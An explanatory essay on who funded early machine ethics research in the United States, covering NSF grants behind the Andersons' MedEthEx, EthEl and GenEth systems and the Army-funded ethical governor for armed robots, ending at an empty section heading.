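# Who paid for machine ethics research, from the first National Science Foundation grant to the Navy's moral competence project

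## What machine ethics is and how American agencies fund research

Machine ethics is research on building computers and robots that take ethics into account when choosing what to do. It became a named field in the mid-2000s. Some of the earliest American funding came from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the civilian agency that supports university science across most disciplines. It made small awards for prototypes. The Army and the Navy also funded research, including a $7.5 million Navy-funded project on moral competence in robots. It is harder to establish whether military funding shaped the questions researchers asked than how much money they received. The answer depends partly on what counts as machine ethics and partly on how an agency comes to fund research.

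### Machines that reason about ethics

The older field of computer ethics studies what people do with computers, such as whether they may copy a file or what a company may do with its customers' records. *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) proposed also studying what the machines themselves do. Colin Allen had driven from Texas almost to the Pacific before he tried a particular credit card at a fuel pump, and the pump rejected it. The card company's computer had flagged the purchase as suspicious because it was nearly 2,000 miles from his home and he hadn't used the card along the way. He resolved the problem by phoning a person. Being refused fuel does little harm, but an automated medical system that refused someone an operation could do serious harm.

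Allen and colleagues argued that ethics should be built into the machine, and not left entirely to the engineers, because modern systems are so complex. Hundreds of people work on the parts of such a system, and often none of them can predict how the whole will act in a new situation. Ordinary product safety, such as keeping a toaster from catching fire, is therefore not enough. A machine that acts on its own among people has to recognize possible harm and choose accordingly. Allen and colleagues put off the question of whether such a machine could be a moral agent in any deep sense. They saw the engineering problem as getting machines to act as if they were moral agents.

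In 2006 James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, distinguished four kinds of ethical agent, a distinction that helps to define the field's limits. Moor (2007) revisited them with examples in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*. Ethical impact agents are machines that merely happen to help or harm someone. Implicit ethical agents are machines whose designers have built ethical considerations into them, usually as safety or security features. A cash machine checks the balance and hands out the right amount, and an aircraft alarm warns the pilot that the ground is near, but neither has principles it could apply to a case its designers did not foresee. Explicit ethical agents can identify the ethically relevant facts of a situation, apply general principles to them, and work out what to do when the principles conflict. Full ethical agents are beings with consciousness and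 free will, such as normal adult humans. Moor thought researchers should study explicit agents, because full agents were too ambitious a goal and implicit ones too modest, though in 2007 he still called an explicit ethical robot "futuristic at the moment".

Moor conceded that the difference between implicit and explicit ethical agents can be a matter of degree, which makes it hard to decide what to include in a funding total. A total that counted every safety interlock would include so much ordinary Pentagon spending on machines that it would be meaningless. Limiting it to programs that reason from principles would still leave unclear cases, such as software that checks each proposed action against a fixed list of written rules. It seems best to count projects whose stated aim was for the machine itself to represent and apply ethical rules, and to exclude ordinary safety engineering.

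### The National Science Foundation

Researchers usually propose their own ideas to NSF. A program officer, the official who runs a funding program in a given field, sends each proposal to at least three outside experts, who judge its intellectual merit and its broader impacts, for instance on teaching or society. The officer then recommends an award or a refusal, and a more senior official, usually the division director, reviews the recommendation. NSF (2006) counted 41,722 proposals and 9,757 awards in fiscal 2005, a success rate of 23 percent. That year, it declined proposals requesting close to $1.8 billion in total that were rated at least as highly as the average funded proposal, so program officers were not choosing by the experts' scores alone.

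NSF had a shorter route for funding untested ideas, the Small Grant for Exploratory Research, or SGER (insiders said "sugar"). NSF introduced it in 1989, as Seiken reported in *NSF Program Attempts To Address Concerns Of Peer Review Critics*, after complaints that reviewers were too conservative to back unorthodox work. The limit was $50,000 at first and later $100,000. In September 2003 NSF doubled it to $200,000, which was still the limit when the agency made its first machine ethics award in 2005.

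Under NSF's proposal guide in those years, an applicant for an SGER wrote two to five pages and had to explain why the work was exploratory and risky. Only NSF staff reviewed the proposal. Awards normally ran for one year, and at most two. With the division director's agreement, a program officer could extend a few especially promising projects by six months and up to $50,000, but a full renewal required an ordinary proposal and outside review. The 387 SGERs of fiscal 2005 averaged about $70,000, well below the limit and roughly half of what an average NSF research grant paid per year.

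Wagner and Alexander (2013), in *Evaluating transformative research programmes*, studied the SGER scheme at NSF's request. NSF staff told them that most awards had followed a conversation between officer and researcher. Unsuitable ideas tended to drop out at that stage, so 76 percent of SGER proposals succeeded in fiscal 2005, more than three times the ordinary rate. Staff could also suggest an SGER to someone with an interesting idea, and they sometimes advised a researcher to develop the promising part of a proposal that outside reviewers had rejected or probably would reject. The division of Information and Intelligent Systems, which covers artificial intelligence, was among the most active users. Wagner and Alexander's statement that the ceiling rose from $200,000 to $400,000 is unreliable, because it does not fit NSF's own documents.

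A program officer could recommend an SGER without outside review, but a senior official still reviewed each recommendation. The board that oversees NSF noted in 2005 that the review process should put at least two staff signatures on every award. An officer could also commit no more than 5 percent of a program's annual budget to SGERs, though this limit had little effect because the awards came to only about half a percent of NSF's research and education budget. An SGER is therefore good evidence that someone inside NSF thought an idea deserved a small grant, but no evidence that the applicant's peers agreed.

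By the end of the decade NSF had split the scheme into two new mechanisms, one for urgent work, such as data collection after a disaster, and the other, the Early-concept Grant for Exploratory Research (EAGER), for untested ideas. NSF's *Proposal Preparation Instructions* capped EAGER grants at $300,000 over at most two years. Applicants now had to contact a program officer before submitting, which the SGER rules had only urged. They also had to explain in five to eight pages why the project did not fit any existing NSF program. Program officers could seek outside opinions in rare cases, provided they told the applicant. Renewals still required full external review.

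### Single-investigator awards from the Army and the Navy

The Army Research Office (ARO) and the Office of Naval Research (ONR) fund university science for their services. Some of the money goes to single-investigator awards, in which one professor, often with a few students, proposes a project and is responsible for it. The Army Research Office's *Broad Agency Announcement for Contracts, Grants, Cooperative Agreements, and Other Transactions* (2004) invited applications from April 2004 to the end of September 2006. It listed the subjects that interested the office, each with the name and e-mail address of an official, and the office strongly encouraged researchers to get in touch before they wrote anything. They could then send a white paper, a short outline of the idea. If the office responded favorably, it might ask for a complete proposal, preferably for three years of work. It also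 offered nine-month awards of up to $50,000 for small ideas.

So researchers proposed the ideas, but the Army expected those ideas to be relevant to its needs. In the fluid dynamics section of its call, the Army Research Office told applicants to address "Army uniqueness and relevance" explicitly, and added that this applied to all its programs. The computing section opened with the Army's plans for a lighter and more mobile force, in which it expected numerous unmanned vehicles to carry sensors, radio relays and weapons. A computer scientist who wanted funding had good reason to look for some connection to those plans.

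Still, the call was for basic research, and the Army Research Office (2017) later said that it deals only with basic research by outside scientists. The Office of Naval Research's *Department of Defense Multidisciplinary Research Program of the University Research Initiative* reproduces the Defense Department's official definition of basic research as systematic study of the fundamental aspects of things "without specific applications towards processes or products in mind". The definition also limits it to fields "related to long-term national security needs". Applied research develops useful devices and methods, or improves prototypes to meet a mission.

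People who argue about military money tend to quote only one half of the definition. A professor with a basic research grant does not owe the Navy a product, but the Navy has a practical reason to pay. The department says it spreads its basic research money widely to learn of new science early. Navy funding therefore does not prove that anyone ordered a weapon, though a researcher cannot rule out military influence just by saying the work was "only basic research."

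### How a MURI topic becomes a project

The Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative, or MURI, is a Defense Department program of large grants to teams, usually from several universities. It starts with a question that officials have chosen. The Army Research Office, the Office of Naval Research (ONR) and their Air Force counterpart each write a set of topics, and each topic has at least one "research topic chief", an official responsible for it. The call for fiscal 2013 had 23 topics. Eight belonged to ONR, and the last of these was "Computational Foundations of Moral Cognition". ONR told applicants to treat the topic descriptions as a frame of reference that did not restrict their choice of approach.

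Teams first sent the topic chief a white paper of no more than four pages, due on 9 October 2012. It had to cover the research problem, the approach, the team, the cost and the "potential impact on DoD capabilities". The chief, working alone or leading a panel of government experts, then had about two weeks to encourage or discourage a full proposal, and might also advise a team to find different partners. The advice was not binding, so a discouraged team could still submit a full proposal of up to 25 pages by 10 December, but it knew that its chances were poor.

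Government scientists judged the full proposals. They gave equal weight to scientific merit, the likely advance in fundamental understanding, potential interest to the Defense Department, and the quality of the investigators. They gave less weight to facilities, contacts with defense laboratories and industry, and a realistic budget. They could consult university researchers under a non-disclosure agreement, but only government employees could decide. They passed their findings to senior defense officials, who made the funding recommendations. A topic could have one winning proposal, several, or none.

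MURI grants were much larger than NSF's exploratory awards. They ran for three years with an option for two more, typically at $1.25 million to $1.5 million a year, so five years at the top of that range came to $7.5 million. The grants were unclassified, and only American universities could receive them. To get the last two years of funding, a team had to show results from the first three and the prospect of advances that could affect the Defense Department's research priorities and technological capabilities.

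A MURI topic chief is involved in more of the process than an NSF program officer is, from the question and the first screening of teams to the later reports. The researchers still reach their own answers, and a topic chief who wants a particular result depends on some team proposing to look for it.

### What award abstracts, final reports and acknowledgments can prove

Anyone tracing a funder's influence relies mostly on public award abstracts, final reports and the acknowledgments in published papers. These are good evidence that the funder paid, but much weaker evidence of influence, because of the procedures described above.

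An award abstract typically gives the recipient, the sum, the dates and a description of the project. The description dates from the start of the work, so it is evidence only of a plan. The abstract also doesn't show whose idea the project was. It looks the same whether a program officer persuaded the applicant to seek an SGER over the telephone or the applicant came with a complete plan. The proposal has more information, including the applicant's other sources of support, which both NSF and the MURI program require, but outsiders seldom see it. The Office of Naval Research treats proposals as sensitive competitive information and discloses their contents only for evaluation.

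Every MURI applicant had to state the project's impact on defense capabilities in both the white paper and the project summary. These statements show what applicants were willing to promise, but because they were required, they are weak evidence of what applicants wanted to find out.

MURI teams must submit a report every year and a final report at the end. These reports are probably the best guide to what a team built, but a poor guide to what went wrong, because the grantee writes them for the agency that decides on further funding. An acknowledgment in a paper is weaker evidence. It shows that a grant supported at least one author, but a researcher with three grants may thank all three funders in every article, regardless of which were interested in it. A missing acknowledgment doesn't prove that the work was unfunded.

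The text of a call for proposals is better evidence of what a funder wanted, because officials wrote it before they chose the winners, though they may have got the idea from researchers they already knew. To show that the money changed what researchers worked on, one must compare their funded work with what they published before the award, or with what others were doing at the time on civilian funds. If a team was already working on the question, the funder selected the team but did not steer it. Selection can also change a field, since only the chosen team can hire students with the money, but that change appears in who publishes most rather than in any one researcher's change of subject.

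## National Science Foundation awards for ethical-reasoning prototypes, from 2005

NSF's first machine ethics award went to Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, who worked with his wife, Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut. By his own account, the idea came to him around 2000, well before any grant. ECN (2018), a trade magazine, quoted him recalling that he had read a book about the making of the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* and realized that much of what its computer, HAL, could do was close to becoming real. NSF supported the couple's research with three awards.

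### Three awards and one program officer

The first award, number 0500133, was an SGER, one of NSF's small exploratory grants. According to NSF's record, *SGER: Towards Machine Ethics* received $110,631, about $40,000 more than the average SGER that year, and ran from January 2005 to December 2006. The record also lists a third investigator, the computer scientist Chris Armen.

Award 1151305, *EAGER: A General Ethical Dilemma Analyzer*, was an EAGER grant, the type that replaced the SGER. According to NSF's record, it paid $76,243 from September 2011 to May 2015, or about $20,000 a year. EAGER grants were limited to two years, so NSF probably gave the team extra time.

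Award 1449155 was for an eldercare robot. Grantome, a website that republishes grant records, gives the abstract but leaves the amount and dates blank. The award probably dates from 2014, since its number starts with 14 and the other two awards' numbers start with the years they began. Grantome lists it as a "standard grant", but NSF's records also use that label for the SGER and the EAGER, so its type is unclear, though the abstract describes the work as exploratory. The SGER and the EAGER totaled $186,874, not counting the robot award.

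All three records list Ephraim Glinert as program officer. At least two of the awards, the SGER and the EAGER, depended largely on his judgment, so all three are better evidence of his lasting interest in machine ethics than of an NSF policy on it.

No NSF award covered January 2007 to August 2011, but the work continued. UConn Today's *The Ethical Robot* (2010) described a robot the Andersons had programmed and mentioned no funder. *GenEth*, a page from Franz, the company whose programming tools they used, credits NSF and their two universities with supporting their later software. The universities probably also supported the work during the gap, mainly by paying the Andersons' salaries. Susan Anderson had also received money from NASA and the National Endowment for the Humanities by 2007, but it is unclear what for.

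### What the SGER promised and what it produced

In the SGER abstract, the team promised two prototypes in limited domains. One would have "an ethical dimension to its advantage", and the other would learn the weights of competing duties. The team also hoped to write a position paper and planned a website and a fall 2005 symposium with AAAI, the main American scientific society for artificial intelligence.

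The symposium took place on schedule, and AAAI (2005) published 19 papers from it, on subjects including Asimov's laws of robotics, a utilitarian mobile robot and the legal status of nonbiological machines. NSF supported the organizers, because organizing the event was part of the project it funded. It is unclear whether NSF also paid for the meeting itself, since the abstract gives no separate amount for it and AAAI's list of contents includes no sponsor. The website was running by 2007. That year the Andersons also published a long argument for the field, in which they answered its critics and credited the NSF award.

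*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes the first prototype, Jeremy, named after the philosopher Jeremy Bentham. The program applied his view that the right action is the one that produces the most pleasure after subtracting displeasure. The user estimated how much each action would please or displease each person, on a scale from 2 to −2, and how likely that was. Jeremy converted the likelihood to 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2, multiplied it by the pleasure rating and added up the results for each action. An action very likely to please one person somewhat (0.8 × 1) and somewhat likely to displease another greatly (0.5 × −2) would score −0.2.

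This was easy to program, but most ethicists reject the theory because it can permit killing one person to save five. The team turned to W. D. Ross, a British philosopher who in 1930 proposed seven prima facie duties, such as keeping promises and avoiding harm. A prima facie duty holds unless a stronger duty outweighs it in a particular case. Ross gave no procedure beyond intuition for deciding which duty is stronger. Anderson and colleagues worried that people could then rationalize whatever they wanted to do, and they set out to have a machine learn a procedure from examples.

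### How MedEthEx learned a rule

Their program MedEthEx advised on one kind of medical dilemma, in which a competent adult has refused a treatment that a health worker recommended. The worker must decide whether to try again to change the patient's mind or accept the refusal.

The team chose medicine because medical ethics had a standard list of only four duties, one of the researchers knew the field, and its experts seemed to agree more often than other ethicists did. None of these reasons came from the funder. In 2007 the Andersons cited the Army's plans for armed robotic vehicles, household robots and self-driving cars as reasons why machine ethics mattered, but they built nothing for the Army.

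Three of the four duties matter in this dilemma: nonmaleficence (avoiding harm), beneficence (improving the patient's life) and respect for autonomy. Each possible action gets a score for each duty. For nonmaleficence, −2 means the action will probably allow severe harm that the worker could have prevented, and +2 means it will probably prevent severe harm. The beneficence scale similarly measures gains and losses in quality of life.

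Trying again always scores −1 for autonomy. Accepting the refusal scores +2 if the patient's decision is fully autonomous and +1 if it is not. A decision is fully autonomous if it rests on a sufficient understanding of the facts and is sufficiently free of outside pressure and of internal constraints such as pain or irrational fear.

The team trained MedEthEx on four cases. The scores below are for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy, in that order. The last column gives the better action's scores minus the worse action's.

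| What the patient refuses, and why | Try again | Accept | Better action | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A life-saving antibiotic, for long-held religious reasons | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | Accept | −4, −4, +3 |
| Medicine that might ease the symptoms of a virus, because of false rumors | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | Accept | 0, −2, +2 |
| Chemotherapy that would add some months of life, from denial of having cancer | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | Try again | +2, +2, −2 |
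| Safe surgery on a disfiguring facial growth, probably from depression | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | Try again | 0, +4, −2 |

In the SGER abstract, the team had promised to learn a weight for each duty, but it proved that fixed weights could not work. Two cases in the table show why. Suppose the program multiplied each difference by that duty's weight and added the results, and the total had to be above zero for the better action. In the chemotherapy case, nonmaleficence and beneficence together would have to weigh more than autonomy. In the antibiotic case, three times the weight of autonomy would have to exceed four times the combined weight of the other two. No set of positive weights can meet both conditions.

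The team instead used inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that derives logical rules from examples marked true or false, to find a rule for when one action is ethically better than another. MedEthEx began with a rule so general that every action counted as better than every other. The antibiotic case gave it one true example (−4, −4, +3), and swapping the two actions gave it a false one (+4, +4, −3). The program then raised the minimum difference required for each duty until the rule rejected the false example but still accepted the true one. When a single set of minimums could not cover all the true examples, the program added another set as an alternative.

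After four cases MedEthEx had four alternatives. It judged an action better than another if any one of these held:

1. The difference for autonomy is at least 3.
2. The differences are at least −1 for nonmaleficence, −3 for beneficence and −1 for autonomy.
3. The difference for nonmaleficence is at least 1 and for autonomy at least −2.
4. The difference for beneficence is at least 3 and for autonomy at least −2.

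In the antibiotic case, accepting the refusal scores 3 higher on autonomy than trying again, so the first alternative applies and the worker should accept, even though the patient will probably die. If the same patient had refused because of a false rumor, accepting would score only +1 on autonomy, and trying again would differ from it by +4, +4, −2. The third alternative would then apply, and the worker should try again.

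MedEthEx learned the principle that a health worker should challenge a patient's refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would allow any harm or deprive the patient of a large benefit. That fits Ross's view that the duty not to harm is stronger than the duty to help. The Andersons said that, as far as they knew, nobody had stated MedEthEx's principle before.

They also reported that the rule gave the right answer in the other 14 of the dilemma's 18 possible cases, which come from combining three levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy. The test was less demanding than it sounds, because the patient's decision is fully autonomous in nine of the 18 cases, and the lesson of the antibiotic case settles all nine. The right answers came from a book by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the project's own ethicist, so the test showed that the program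 could extend a consistent view to new cases, but not that ethicists in general shared that view.

### EthEl: from giving advice to acting

EthEl, which the Andersons had described by 2007, came closer to the first of the promised prototypes because it could act on the rule on its own, whereas MedEthEx left the decision to a person. It reminded elderly patients to take their medicine and decided when to tell an overseer, probably a doctor, about a refusal. The Andersons did not retrain it. They treated notifying the overseer as equivalent to trying again to change the patient's mind, because both involved the same three duties.

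The overseer gave EthEl the time the medicine was due, how much harm missing it could do and how many hours that harm would take to develop. The overseer also entered the same details for the expected benefit. EthEl then adjusted its scores as the hours passed. At first, reminding the patient would interfere with autonomy for little gain. As the possible harm or loss of benefit grew, the scores would reach the point where the rule favored a reminder and, if the patient ignored it, a message to the overseer. The scores would reach that point sooner for a medicine the patient urgently needed than for one that made little difference.

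By 2010 the Andersons had a rule of this kind running on Nao, a toddler-sized robot. UConn Today reported that nobody had programmed a robot to behave ethically before, which is true only if that means an explicit ethical agent, one that reasons from principles. The robot chose only between reminding, waiting and notifying, and a doctor supplied the medical facts. Michael Anderson told UConn Today that if robots had "ethics inside them", people would trust them more and let them do more.

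### GenEth and the Ethical Turing Test

MedEthEx started with a given set of duties. The EAGER award paid for a program that could work out the relevant duties with an ethicist, in any field. Anderson and Anderson (2014) presented that program, GenEth. The ethicist describes a case, says which action is better, and names the features that matter, such as harm or respect for a driver's autonomy. GenEth infers a duty from each feature. The duty is to maximize the feature if it is present in the better action or absent from the worse one, and to minimize it if the reverse is true. The program then learns a rule much as MedEthEx did.

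GenEth also checks for contradictions. If the ethicist has given opposite verdicts on two cases with identical scores, and both verdicts are right, the description of the cases must be missing something. The ethicist then has to add a feature or use a finer scale. In the main example, an automated system has to decide whether to take control of a car from its driver. Scores for preventing harm to people at first ran from −1 to +1, but the ethicist widened the scale to −2 to +2 after a case in which a driver braked for a bale of hay with another vehicle close behind.

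The EAGER abstract included a plan to check the rules through independent consultation. The Andersons did this with what they called an Ethical Turing Test. In Alan Turing's original test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by their answers. In 2000, Colin Allen and two coauthors had proposed a moral version in which a judge compares a machine's conduct with an ordinary person's. The Andersons thought ordinary conduct was too low a standard, so they compared GenEth's choices with those of ethicists.

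Five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, refusals of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Their answers matched GenEth's in 123 of 140 cases, or 88 percent. All five matched it on 17 questions, and a majority did on the other 11.

These figures somewhat overstate the program's success. About 60 percent of the questions were cases on which GenEth had trained, and the paper does not give a separate agreement rate for the new ones. One of the five ethicists was the project's own, and he or she agreed with GenEth every time. The other four agreed with it 85 percent of the time overall, with individual rates from 75 to 89 percent. The Andersons had also set no exact pass mark, asking only for a "significant number" of matching answers. They thought that rewording the questions to make the ethical features clearer would raise the score. It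 might, but it would also steer the ethicists toward the features that GenEth uses.

The ethicists disagreed with GenEth most often about patients who refuse treatment. The team had used this same dilemma for MedEthEx, partly because it expected experts in medical ethics to agree. Anderson and Anderson replied that people are less likely to put a machine in charge of such an ethically sensitive subject, and that agreement was clearer in the other three areas. That is a reasonable defense of GenEth, but it leaves MedEthEx with a weaker foundation than the team had assumed.

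### The eldercare robot

The third award extended the method from single dilemmas to a robot's whole working day. Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, argued that even basic choices have an ethical side. For instance, a robot that stays fully active instead of in sleep mode uses more energy and wears out sooner. They therefore wanted a robot to compare all its ethically significant actions continuously, not only when it faced an obvious dilemma.

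The robot would score each available action on every duty, sort the actions by comparing them in pairs using the learned rule, and carry out the one ranked first. It could then explain its choice by citing the part of the rule that decided it and the cases that part came from.

According to the award abstract, Michael Anderson planned to define a comprehensive set of such actions for an eldercare robot, learn a rule for ranking them and check the rule with another Ethical Turing Test. He would try it in a simulated assisted-living facility and then in a laboratory, on a robot called UBR-1. The Andersons did use a physical robot, though apparently a different one. Their 2017 poster with Vincent Berenz of the Max Planck Institute, *Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, presented a Nao and credited all three NSF awards. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz,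 2018) reported that the method ran on both a simulated robot and a real one.

### Objections and replies

MedEthEx learned from four cases and GenEth's driving rule came from six, so an obvious objection is that these are too few to teach a machine ethics. The Andersons replied that ethicists agree on few cases, and that inductive logic programming copes with small numbers of cases better than statistical methods do. It also produces rules that people can read, whereas many statistical methods give answers without reasons. The Andersons regarded the rules as provisional and expected new cases to refine them.

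The driving rule shows how much refining might be necessary. One part of it ranks an action above another if it does more to keep the car in its lane, and another part does so if it does more to protect people from harm, in both cases regardless of the action's other effects. If one action kept the car in its lane and the other saved a pedestrian, the rule would rank each above the other, and a robot could not put them in order. None of the six cases set lane-keeping against safety, so they gave GenEth no basis for ranking one above the other. An ethicist could correct this with one more case, but would first have to notice the problem.

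The method's reliance on ethicists drew more criticism. Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, credited the Andersons with doing more than anyone else to develop the field, but argued that moral intuitions are a poor basis for it. Experiments have found that irrelevant details can sway people's intuitions, and Hooker and Kim saw no sign that professional ethicists do better. They quoted the Andersons' view that long and careful thought about ethics produces real expertise. The evidence against that view is indirect. Hooker and Kim acknowledged in a footnote that the review they cited examined whether ethicists live up to their own beliefs, not how reliable their intuitions are.

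The method also gives no answer where ethicists disagree. The Andersons accepted this, saying that machines should not make decisions in such cases. They expected the problem to be limited, because people agree more readily about how machines should treat humans than about how humans should treat each other. GenEth can also show where a disagreement lies, such as over which features matter or how much. Hooker and Kim answered that a machine cannot always avoid deciding, since doing nothing is also a choice. This problem is less serious for a robot that hands out medicine, which can usually call a doctor, than for a car about to hit something, which has no time to consult anyone.

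Hooker and Kim's other main objection concerned autonomy. They imagined a company that gives false testimony to send an innocent manager to prison, which pleases the media and benefits 10,000 shareholders. They argued that, to rule this out, the Andersons' system would have to score the violation of the manager's autonomy at −10,001, although −2 would be enough with only one shareholder. This would be a strong objection to a program that adds up scores, as Jeremy did, but MedEthEx's rule does not add them up. Under the rule's first alternative, a large enough difference in autonomy decides the case regardless of the benefit on the other side. A rule of that form could protect the manager without such an extreme score, provided that ethicists had included a suitable case in the training.

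## The Army contract for an ethical governor on armed robots, 2006–2009

In 2006 the Army Research Office began paying Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech), for research on a machine that would apply ethical rules to killing. Arkin had worked on intelligent robots for twenty years, with a heavy emphasis on military uses. The award was $290,000 over three years, according to Georgia Tech's *Robot Ethics Proposal Funded By DoD* (2006).

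### What the Army paid for

The contract paid about $97,000 a year, and in total about $103,000 more than the Andersons' SGER and EAGER awards combined. Arkin's final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), lists three graduate students supported at half time, one undergraduate at 38 percent and Arkin himself at 10 percent. The report's cover form gives the period as July to November 2006. That must be a mistake, because Arkin called the work a three-year project and dated the report September 2009.

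Arkin proposed the project himself, probably in answer to the open call that ran from 2004 to 2006. His proposal suited the Army's plans for armed unmanned vehicles, but that does not mean an official asked for it.

In *Lethality and Autonomous Robots*, Arkin and Moshkina framed the two tasks as questions. They would answer the first, "What is acceptable?", with an opinion survey in the first year. The second, "What can be done?", called for an "artificial conscience", software that would hold a robot to the laws of war and the rules of engagement. The laws of war are international rules such as the Geneva Conventions. Rules of engagement are a military's own orders about when, where and against whom its forces may use weapons.

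Georgia Tech announced three aims for the work. Robots might act more humanely than people do under great stress, and the university cited the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq as an example. The software would also warn commanders about the ethical consequences of their decisions and make clear who was accountable for them.

Both tasks relied on a distinction between two kinds of armed robot. A robot that is an extension of the soldier fires only when a person decides it should. An autonomous robot receives a mission from a person but makes its own decisions within it, including decisions to kill. In a later chapter for the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), Arkin stressed that such a robot has no more freedom than a soldier, since it may use lethal force only in support of its mission.

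### The opinion survey

Lilia Moshkina, a graduate student in Arkin's laboratory, ran the survey with him. *Lethality and Autonomous Systems* (Moshkina and Arkin 2007) reports that they advertised to roboticists in a professional newsletter and magazine and at conferences. They looked for other respondents in online discussion groups, at Arkin's talks and among Georgia Tech's officer cadets. Articles in *The Economist* and *Der Spiegel* also publicized the survey. Anyone interested had to request a link. The team sent out 618 working invitations, and 504 people responded. The team also wrote directly to 268 state legislators in Georgia and Oregon, of whom 13 responded. Of the 517 total responses, 430 were complete enough to use.

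These 430 people had selected themselves, as Moshkina and Arkin acknowledged, and were not a cross-section of any country. Fifty-four percent had done robotics research, 30 percent had military experience and 16 percent had policymaking experience, with some overlap. The 116 people with none of these backgrounds represented the general public. Only 11 percent of respondents were women, and 86 percent had a positive attitude to robots. Moshkina and Arkin ran statistical tests only on the roboticists, the group they thought they had reached most evenly.

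Self-selection could have pushed the results either way. Of the 87 people who did not finish, 43 percent stopped where the questions about using soldiers and robots in war began. Moshkina and Arkin suspected that the subject made these people uncomfortable, in which case the survey lost some likely objectors. It may also have attracted others through *No Evil Robots*, a web page that urged roboticists not to build autonomous killing machines and linked to the survey under the words "Have an opinion?"

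Respondents rated a human soldier, a robot under a soldier's control and an autonomous robot in six roles and four combat situations. Only the questions about combat situations explicitly mentioned taking human life. The table gives the share who agreed or strongly agreed that each use was acceptable.

| Use | Human soldier | Robot under a soldier's control | Autonomous robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 91% | 93% | 85% |
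| Sentry duty | 88% | 87% | 73% |
| Direct combat | 81% | 68% | 40% |
| Crowd control | 78% | 54% | 30% |
| Taking life in open war on home territory | 83% | 66% | 41% |
| Taking life in covert operations on home territory | 58% | 46% | 22% |

The survey's best-known figure, that 56 percent of respondents rejected killing by autonomous robots, is an average across the four situations. The share who rejected it was 65 percent for covert operations on home territory and lower for open war. On average, 45 percent of policymakers and 44 percent of people with military experience accepted killing by autonomous robots, compared with 31 percent of roboticists and 25 percent of the general public.

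Sixty-six percent of respondents wanted robots to meet higher ethical standards than soldiers, 32 percent wanted the same standards and 2 percent wanted lower ones. Fifty-nine percent thought a robot should be able to refuse an unethical order. If an autonomous robot killed someone by mistake, 77 percent would hold senior officers significantly responsible and 71 percent the robot's designer. Forty-one percent would also blame the robot.

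Sixty-nine percent of respondents thought robots would make wars easier to start, while only 5 percent thought they would make wars harder to start. Moshkina and Arkin connected this with saving soldiers' lives, the benefit respondents recognized most often, because a government that expects fewer losses may go to war more readily. The software in the second task could not address that worry because it governs only how a robot fights.

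The answers about civilians were also awkward for the project, because Arkin hoped to show that robots could protect civilians better than soldiers do. Although the respondents mostly liked robots, only 53 percent saw saving civilian lives as a significant benefit of military robots, while 67 percent saw the risk to civilians as a significant concern.

The Army had therefore paid for, and Arkin had published, findings that gave little encouragement to anyone who wanted to field autonomous weapons. That counts against the simple view that sponsored research pleases its sponsor. But the survey's stated purpose was to "understand, define, and shape expectations regarding battlefield robotics", and the word "shape" gives some support to critics who later accused the project of making armed robots look acceptable.

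### How the governor decides whether a robot may fire

Arkin set out the design of the artificial conscience in a 117-page technical report in 2007. The security expert Schneier (2008) called the report fascinating in a blog post, *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, and quoted Arkin's warning that these first steps were "very preliminary and subject to major revision". The design had four parts: a governor that stops unethical actions, ordinary robot behaviors with built-in ethical limits, an adaptor that changes the robot's conduct after it has done wrong, and an advisor that tells people what they are responsible for. The final report describes prototypes of every part except the behaviors with built-in limits.

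The ethical governor sits between the software that controls the robot's behavior and the machinery that carries it out. Arkin named it after the device James Watt added to the steam engine to keep its speed within safe bounds. When the software proposes a lethal action, the governor checks it. If the action is unethical, the governor blocks it and has the robot either hold fire or take an acceptable alternative.

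To decide whether ρ belongs to the set, the governor needs rules and facts. Each rule contains a plain-English description, its legal source, a marker showing whether it applies to the current mission, and a logical formula. One prohibition protects cultural property such as religious buildings and monuments. Its formula is true if the system has identified a target near a cultural landmark. Prohibitions come from the laws of war, which stay in long-term memory, and from the rules of engagement, which the team loads for each mission. Obligations, such as "Enemy convoys must be engaged," come only from the rules of engagement.

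The software takes facts from the robot's sensors, its mission orders and any outside intelligence, and turns them into simple statements, such as that the target is inside the area where the robot may fire, or that it is close to a hospital. It does this again every time the control software proposes an action, and a logic program then tests the rules against the statements.

The robot may fire only if a person has authorized lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, and if the attack serves a military need. The governor then applies four tests in order:

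1. The system has identified the target with enough certainty. Each identification carries a certainty score, and commanders set the minimum score before the mission.
2. No active prohibition is true. A single violation is enough to block the shot.
3. At least one active obligation is true.
4. Some way of attacking keeps the harm to civilians and their property in proportion to the target's importance.

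If the certainty score is too low, the robot can maneuver to get a better view. If an identified enemy has surrendered or is wounded, the robot counts that person as a noncombatant and calls friendly forces to take him prisoner.

The third test is whether the robot's orders require the attack. This is unusual because a soldier may often fire at a lawful target without having a duty to do so, but Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) argued in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* that permission was not enough for a robot. Combined with the prohibitions, the requirement leaves the robot fewer occasions to fire than permission would. Because someone wrote the obligation and someone accepted it for the mission, an investigator could also trace a killing back to those people.

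*Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, a later overview by Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, described this as a variant of the Andersons' approach. But MedEthEx had to learn how to settle conflicts between duties, whereas the governor has no such conflicts to settle among its rules because a prohibition always overrides an obligation. That makes the governor a borderline case of an explicit ethical agent, since people did most of the hard moral thinking when they wrote the laws of war. Arkin and colleagues thought the design would also work outside the military, and a version of it later appeared in healthcare research.

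### The collateral damage check

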